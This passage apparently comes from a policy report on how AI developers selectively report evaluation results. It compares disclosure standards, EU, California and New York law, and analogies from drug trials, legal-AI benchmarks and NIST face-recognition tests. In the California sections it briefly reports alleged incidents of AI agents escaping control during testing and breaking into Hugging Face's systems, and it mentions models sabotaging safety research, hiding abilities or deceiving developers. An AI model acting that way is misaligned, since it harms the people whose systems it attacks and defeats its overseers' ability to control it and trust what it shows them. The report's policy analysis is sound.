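Staufer and colleagues designed audit cards to record who ran a test, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

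The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 0.86. Most reports described the scope and method of the tests at least briefly, but only seven gave any information about the testers' access and resources, and only three about how the testers were chosen or paid. A report could get full marks on review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying the lack of review. An audit card can reveal a conflict of interest behind a published result, but it isn't designed to reveal whether other results were left out.

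*EvalCards* proposes a shorter document that lists a model's capability and safety tests. Each result comes with its metric and, for comparison, a zero-shot score (the model's score without worked examples). Developers also list any other prompting methods they tested. To keep the work manageable for small teams, the format covers "whatever evaluations have been run" and does not require specific benchmarks or a complete set of tests.

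The proposal's sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, gives "N.A" as the zero-shot score for six of the ten benchmarks, so readers can see which scores are missing and ask about them. But the card would give no sign of an eleventh benchmark that the developer had run and left off. *EvalCards* itself warns of "compliance washing", in which a company meets a legal duty by disclosing something, however incomplete or flattering.

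The AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that test AI, has published similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the minimum to report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every score.

The note also recommends "selective disclosure", meaning withholding material for safety reasons and not because a score is embarrassing. It advises evaluators to hold back dangerous test questions, methods of getting around safeguards, and part of any test set that developers might otherwise train on, and to give the public less detail than trusted institutions or the model's developer. This is sensible advice about what to cut from a report, but the note does not recommend that evaluators list the tests they ran and never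 reported.

### What the three laws require

Unlike the standards, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws that companies must follow. The table describes these laws as of December 2026. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
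| What must be public | A summary of the training content. Under the Code, also a summarised risk report where risk assessment or mitigation requires it | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement | The same as in California |
| What goes only to a regulator | Technical documentation, on request. Under the Code, the full risk report | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | The same as in California |
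| Who decides on redactions | The developer, for the public version | The developer, which must describe and justify them | The developer, which must describe and justify them |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

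The American laws cover catastrophic risks, and the Code's risk reports cover what the Act calls systemic risks. None of the three laws requires a company to publish its scores on ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so a developer can still omit them from its announcement. Officials still keep the terms of the federal government's voluntary pre-release testing secret, so the public has no known right to those results either.

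### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on August 2, 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, including its test methods and results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The public gets a summary of the content used for training but has no right to the test results.

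The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk. According to Chae and colleagues, it presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, document the work, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

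Signatories deal with three documents:

- The Model Documentation Form records facts such as the model's properties, licence, training process and energy use. It marks which information is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Signatories need not publish it, though the Code encourages them to consider doing so.
- The Safety and Security Model Report goes to the AI Office. It must include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and how scores compare across settings and versions of the model. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
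- The public version is a summary of that report, with a high-level description of the risk assessment's results. The developer may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The requirement to send the AI Office all relevant results is the most direct rule against selective reporting in any of these standards or laws. The random samples also help, because a developer can't pick only the most reassuring answers. But these rules protect the regulator, and a signatory has to publish the summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which the signatory judges first. An outsider who reads a one-paragraph summary can't tell how many results the AI Office has received.

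Under the Code, signatories also give the AI Office any available reports by outside testers, as far as confidentiality allows. The testers are supposed to keep control over publishing their findings. That is better for them than a contract that lets the developer edit their text, but the Code doesn't override the confidentiality terms they have agreed to.

The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. For a company with revenue below €500 million, the fixed ceiling of €15 million is higher than 3%. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2, 2026, so any case would be at most four months old.

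### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's main reporting duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping control. A test for racial bias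 would not normally measure a risk of this kind.

By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report. The report has to summarise:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments that the company conducted under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework

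A company can put the disclosures SB 53 requires in its system card, so the law has made part of a voluntary document compulsory. The company still has a great deal of control over that part. It writes the framework, which determines what counts as an assessment under it. It also writes the summaries of those assessments, and the law does not define how detailed they must be.

SB 53 places only a limited duty on companies to report the work of outside evaluators. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but SB 53 would not expressly require a company in that position to do so. The company would have to disclose the extent of the evaluator's involvement, and summarise the finding only if the test was part of an assessment under its framework. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

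The compute threshold leaves another gap, because a company with a more efficient training method could build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the law would not require a transparency report for it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but changing them would take new legislation.

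#### Redactions and reports to the state

A company may redact its published documents without the state's approval to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These rules resemble the terms METR negotiated for its November report on Anthropic, where readers learned roughly what was missing. But the rules apply only to information that a company removes from a document. A company that never writes an unwelcome result into its summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it would not have to describe or justify the omission.

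Other information goes only to the state. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law. The public will get anonymised, combined information about incidents in annual reports starting in 2027.

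#### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53's general rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be its most useful provision against selective reporting. The law also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Publishing one reassuring score while hiding several alarming ones could break these rules even if the published score is accurate.

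A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, it might argue that a high score came from a faulty run. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, which would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

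### A complaint and a lawsuit in California

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The group said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

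OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. The complaint was about safeguards rather than missing results, but it shows one benefit of compulsory publication, which is that outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised in one public document with what it reported in another. It also shows the weakness of a law that holds companies to rules they write themselves, because a company can argue about what it meant.

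California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI over the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He served the company with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on November 16. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and failing to safeguard its tests.

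The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case because unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other laws, but the lawsuit does not directly test what companies must publish.

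The state's allegations against OpenAI show how much test information can stay private. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

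SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report those incidents. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and does little damage may meet none of these conditions.

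### New York's RAISE Act

New York's reporting rules are almost the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires large frontier developers to publish the same summaries of assessments, results and outside involvement. It has the same ban on misleading statements, good-faith defence and grounds for redaction. One small difference is that a developer must describe its framework "in detail", a phrase California's law does not use.

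New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will handle registration and incident reports. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. Staff who read system cards closely could matter more than the higher fine, because noticing that a summary leaves out a standard test takes some expertise.

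New York, like California, requires developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from disclosure under New York's public-records law. The state's first annual report with anonymised incident data is due in 2028.

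### Five runs and one published result

Suppose a large developer tests whether a new model could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. It runs the test five times, by three methods:

| Method | Scores |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 22% and 26% |
| Safeguards off | 48% and 54% |
| Safeguards off, with search tools | 67% |

The developer's framework treats 60% as a sign of serious danger. In the system card, the developer reports only the 22% result and states that the model poses little risk.

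Under STREAM, the developer should publish the results with safeguards off or state that it ran no such tests. Because it did neither, it would lose the point for alternative conditions. It could gain that point by falsely claiming that it had run no such tests and giving a reason, and a reviewer who saw only the card would not know. The missing 26% is a smaller problem because the developer could truthfully answer "one" to STREAM's question about how many runs the published figure covers.

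A developer using an EvalCard would have to list other prompting methods it had tested, but switching off safeguards isn't clearly a prompting method. Audit cards and the government institutes' note would require the developer to explain its method and the limits of the result. An honest account of those limits should mention that safeguards were on. Neither document expressly requires the developer to report the other four scores. All of these standards are voluntary, so no one can penalise a developer for ignoring them.

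The EU Code is clearest on which results must be reported. If the model falls under the systemic-risk rules and the developer has signed the Code's safety chapter, the 48%, 54% and 67% scores belong in its report to the AI Office, because they are plainly relevant to understanding the danger. The 26% score probably belongs there too, since it shows how much the score varies between runs. The public could still get a high-level description without any of the five numbers.

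In California, and in New York from January, whether the developer must report its tests with safeguards off depends on its framework. If the developer has committed to such tests in the framework, they are part of an assessment whose results it must summarise. A fair summary would have to mention that one score passed the danger threshold, though it need not list all five scores. If the framework doesn't mention such tests, the developer could argue that they were research outside the required assessment.

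Despite that argument, the developer could still be accused of violating the ban on misleading statements, because it knew of a 67% score and told the public that the risk was low. A case against it would be harder to win if it had published the 22% score with a note that safeguards were on and drawn no conclusion about risk. It might also defend the original wording by showing that its safeguards were very hard to bypass.

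These laws work only if someone learns of the unreported runs. Outside databases such as Evaluation Cards would probably not contain them. The AI Office can demand documents, and California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but both need a reason to ask. The first warning would probably come from an employee. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at these companies, and that protection may do more against selective reporting than the law's list of required summaries.

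STREAM's sample text describes a way to make such a warning unnecessary. Before testing, its imaginary developer tells the British and American AI institutes which results would put the model in a higher risk category. If a real developer did this and also named its three methods in advance, the institutes would know to ask for the 67%.

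## Opt-in and public-by-default reporting compared across the cases

Whether anyone learns of a score like that 67% depends partly on whether results are published by default or only if the developer opts in. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who publishes | Who can remove | If the developer does nothing | Trace of a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
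| System cards and announcements | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer | No result appears | A change log, if the developer keeps one |
| Community scores on Hugging Face | Anyone | Whoever opens the pull request | The model's author. Benchmark maintainers can hide the whole model | The score stays up | A closed pull request |
| Every Eval Ever | Anyone | The maintainers | Nobody, but maintainers can mark a record as retracted | The score stays up | The full record, with a flag |
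| Arena, unreleased models | Arena | Arena, if the developer opts in | The developer, by not opting in | No score appears | None |
| Arena, public models | Arena | Arena | Arena | The score appears | A public list of models retired from battles |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR | METR | Each company could redact non-public information or leave | Its non-public information presumably stays private | A note on important redactions, but none if a company left |
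| Epoch AI's and CAISI's tests of released models | The tester | The tester | The tester | The result stays up | Up to the tester |
| California's SB 53 summaries | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer, by redaction | The developer breaks the law | A description of what it removed |

The default matters most when nobody has made a decision, as when LG was slow to answer a proposed score for its model. It matters less on Hugging Face when a developer dislikes a score, because the developer can veto it.

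Developers cannot remove results from Every Eval Ever, from Arena's rankings of public models, or from Epoch AI's and CAISI's tests of released models. Those testers mostly work with models that outsiders can already use, so they don't have to give developers a veto to get access.

### The argument for developer consent

The argument for consent is that the developer should decide which results appear because outsiders misconfigure models, rivals or pranksters can post false scores, some results are hazardous, and the developer knows its own system best.

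Outsiders do misconfigure models. Batzner and colleagues found that Pythia scored zero on one reasoning test because the test software cut off each answer at the first line break. Pythia's answers all began with a line break, so the software recorded them as blank. Such mistakes can affect many models at once on leaderboards. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes a scoring correction that raised the average result on a mathematics test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

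Developers misconfigure tests too, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, and they have more reason to look for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them. Suppose ten outsiders test a model whose true score is 60%. Because of faulty settings, five get 55% and five get 65%. If the developer removes the five low scores as misconfigured, each removal will be correct, but the average will rise from an accurate 60% to 65%.

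Scores can also be false, since Hugging Face doesn't check that anyone ran a test. But the user who posted the placeholder score of 0.01 also merged it, so a rule requiring the owner's consent would not have kept it out. Requiring consent also doesn't protect readers from false scores that make the developer's model look better.

Some test questions and methods for getting around safeguards are hazardous to publish, but a percentage score alone rarely is. STREAM shows that a developer can omit dangerous details without hiding the whole test. METR's November report on Anthropic was a harder case because the data itself might have helped competitors, but METR could still tell readers roughly what was missing.

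Developers often know their systems best, but OpenAI was able to make its case about the ARC-AGI-3 harness by publishing an analysis, without the power to delete the official score. A developer may also prefer settings that customers can't buy, as with the preview of o3.

The four premises support corrections, redactions and replies better than they support a veto. A more practical reason for testers to accept a veto is that the developer might otherwise refuse them access. This reason is strong for unreleased models and internal data, but weak for a model that anyone can download or pay to use.

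### The argument for publication by default

The argument for public-by-default reporting is that developers gain from omitting bad results, readers cannot see what is missing, and testers can correct errors in public, so a result should appear unless there is a good reason to remove it.

Developers have an incentive to omit bad results, as the interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest, but the limited evidence in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not show how often they do so.

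Publication by default would show readers results that would otherwise go unmentioned, but only if someone other than the developer holds them. It would put an outsider's result of 52% on a model page without revealing the developer's own private runs. It could reveal more at Arena, which has the scores of the versions that developers tested and rejected.

The premise about correcting errors in public is the weakest, because people often keep using a faulty number. Developers continued to cite Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse questioned many of its answers. A small developer may also miss a false score for its model, and under publication by default that score stays up.

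### Antidepressant trials

Medical researchers have measured how selective publication affects a body of evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives plans for drug trials before they start, so it knows about trials that never reach a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with the published articles.

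| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs' effect appeared 32% larger overall in the journals, and between 11% and 69% larger for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them.

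Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in a follow-up covering 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. The published effect size was 0.05 too high for the newer drugs, compared with 0.10 for the older ones.

Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals and then US law began to require companies to register trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major role in the improvement, but they note that lawsuits and public attention might have brought it about anyway. Enforcement was weak, and the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

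Publication did not guarantee an accurate account either. Two negative trials of the drug desvenlafaxine appeared only in a combined article, which also changed how it handled patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covered 105 trials, including the original 74. Of the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 25 were published. Ten of those were reported as positive because the articles omitted or switched outcomes, and another five had abstracts that presented the treatment as effective. An AI developer can similarly publish a benchmark result using the most flattering settings.

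The 32% figure can't be applied to AI models. No regulator has a complete list of AI tests to compare with the published ones. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but under the Code of Practice, developers promise it only results relevant to systemic risk. Reporting bias could be larger for AI, because a developer can run a benchmark many times in the time it takes to recruit patients for one drug trial. It could also be smaller, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, while few could afford to repeat a drug trial.

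### Legal software whose makers could withdraw

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared legal AI products with human lawyers on seven tasks. Vals AI tested a product only with the vendor's approval and let each vendor choose which tasks to enter. A vendor could withdraw from any task or from the whole study before publication.

Vendors opted in to 25 combinations of a product and a task, then withdrew five (20%). LexisNexis withdrew three after Vals AI had written the report. Harvey withdrew from a task on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, and vLex from one on building chronologies.

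Harvey averaged 77.5% on its six remaining tasks. Only one product still had a published score for EDGAR research, 55.2%. If Harvey had also scored 55.2% on that task, its seven-task average would have been 74.3%, but the public can't tell whether it did better or worse.

The withdrawals don't prove that the scores were bad. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) quotes LexisNexis as saying that a significant product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". The reason is plausible, but a vendor that often upgrades its product could use it to dismiss almost any result.

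In February 2025, Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* said that a separate Vals AI study of legal research would include LexisNexis and all four vendors from the first report. None of the five appeared in the study, *VLAIR*, which Vals AI published in October. It covered ChatGPT and three specialist products, which all scored between 74% and 78%.

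According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. The first report marked withdrawn results from Harvey and vLex with a "W" and named LexisNexis in the text. The second report named none of the vendors that withdrew, so readers had to learn about vLex's withdrawal from the legal press.

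The first study still published 20 results with vendors' consent, some of which might not exist otherwise. An earlier Stanford study found significant rates of invented answers in products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, but it drew criticism over its methods. Legaltech Hub's chief executive, Nikki Shaver, said vendors were keen to join the Vals AI study because they saw the benefit of greater transparency.

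The comparison fits unreleased AI models better than released ones. Vals AI relied on vendors for access to their products, much as METR relies on Anthropic for access to unreleased models. Anyone can test a released model without asking. The 20% figure is also a poor guide to how often developers would withdraw, because it comes from only five vendors, one of which made three of the five withdrawals.

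### Face recognition tests with no late exit

The US standards agency, NIST, lets developers decide whether to enter its face recognition tests but not whether to publish the results. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the agency publishes all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any record of it, but only until NIST receives its software. The developer must therefore consent to publication before it knows the results.

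Many developers have accepted these terms. One 2019 set of results covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and a university, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported two newcomers and new entries from half a dozen returning developers.

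Because so many developers took part, NIST could study the whole field. In December 2019 it published a report on how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms differed between demographic groups, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. If developers had been able to withdraw bad results, the report could have made the field look fairer than it was.

NIST also guards against misconfiguration without giving developers a veto. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that the agency first runs the software on sample images and checks that its output matches the output from the developer's machines. If the outputs differ, the developer can send a new version or ask NIST to continue anyway. NIST can also rerun the test if errors are discovered afterward.

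Developers can submit only one algorithm every four months, partly to stop them from tuning their software to the test. That limits them to about three a year, far fewer than the 27 versions from Meta that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena.

NIST's system has gaps too. Its main results pages list only a developer's two newest algorithms, even if an older one performed better, though the old reports stay in an archive. If software is too slow to finish the test, NIST posts no results for it but reserves the right to state that the software failed.

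Developers can also run their own tests first and enter only software they expect to do well. NIST accepts prototypes, so a company could repeat what Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick and enter a version that customers never get.

These rules would be harder to apply to large AI models. NIST receives face recognition software as a compiled file, runs it on its own computers and doesn't let it connect to outside servers. The leading closed models run on their developers' servers, where the developers could see the test questions or change the model. Face recognition also has a few agreed measures of error, while developers of general-purpose models can choose among hundreds of benchmarks. A company that must publish every result on one benchmark can still choose not to use that benchmark.

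### Designs between the two defaults

#### A right of reply instead of removal

Hugging Face could stop authors from removing community scores and let them attach a note instead. In the GPQA example, readers would see both scores and the developer's explanation for the gap.

A note does not remove a fabricated score, and a developer could attach the same vague objection to every low result. A note also doesn't change a model's rank on a leaderboard. If the operator left disputed scores out of the ranking, developers could remove a score just by objecting to it, but if the operator kept them in, a faulty score could lower a model's rank.

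#### Removal only by a neutral party

A neutral party could remove fabricated scores without letting developers delete accurate ones. The old Open LLM Leaderboard had part of such a system. Developers reported failed evaluations to Hugging Face, which promised to rerun them if it was at fault.

Neutral referees are hard to find, though. Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Vals AI had at least one customer among the vendors in each of its legal studies. A short public list of grounds for removal, such as a fabricated run or the wrong model, would limit the damage a biased referee could do. The referee would also need enough staff to handle disputes in a database as large as Every Eval Ever.

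#### A time limit for corrections

Before publishing, testers could give the developer a fixed period to point out errors. METR gave companies a week with its draft of the *Frontier Risk Report*. A deadline keeps a developer from stalling indefinitely, but even a short delay matters when new models come out so often. With a 14-day wait, an outsider who tested Claude Fable 5.2 on its launch day, November 9, could not have published until November 23, six days after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

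Delay also gives companies a reason to dismiss the results. After the second Vals AI study, Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported complaints that such scores were meaningless because about three months had passed between testing and publication.

Alternatively, the tester could publish immediately and mark the score as under review. The developer's objection would lapse after two weeks unless the tester or a neutral party upheld it. Testers should still be able to correct their own errors after the two weeks, because some take much longer to find. Epoch AI released its major correction of FrontierMath 14 months after it tested o3.

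#### Registration before the test

Of these designs, only registration can reveal tests whose results no outsider has seen. If a developer registers the settings and number of attempts as well as the benchmarks, it also can't quietly switch to a method that produces better scores.

A developer could get around a register by running 20 benchmarks in private and registering only the ten on which its model did well. This is much harder with a drug trial, which takes months and involves hundreds of patients. Developers also test models constantly during training, so a register of every run would be enormous. A more practical register would cover only the final tests of a model that a company plans to release, but an employee or auditor would still have to report any tests run privately beforehand.

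The uncollected fines in medicine show that a register also needs enforcement. Without it, developers may not take part, as the empty test-plan fields in Evaluation Cards suggest.

#### Visible records of withdrawn scores

A public record of withdrawals would take very little work. On Hugging Face, the model page could state that the author had removed one community score and link to the closed pull request, which already contains the number. Readers would then learn of the removal without having to look for closed requests, which few think to do.

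A record of a withdrawal is less useful if it omits the score. Readers can see from Harvey's "W" that a result is missing, but not whether it was 30% or 90%. Vendors may also refuse to take part if their withdrawals will be made public, so a tester that needs their permission might get fewer results.

For a released model, the tester doesn't need permission and can keep the score, the developer's reason and the date in the record, leaving out only hazardous details. A reader could then see that the developer had removed a 52% score and ask whether "wrong settings" was a good enough reason.
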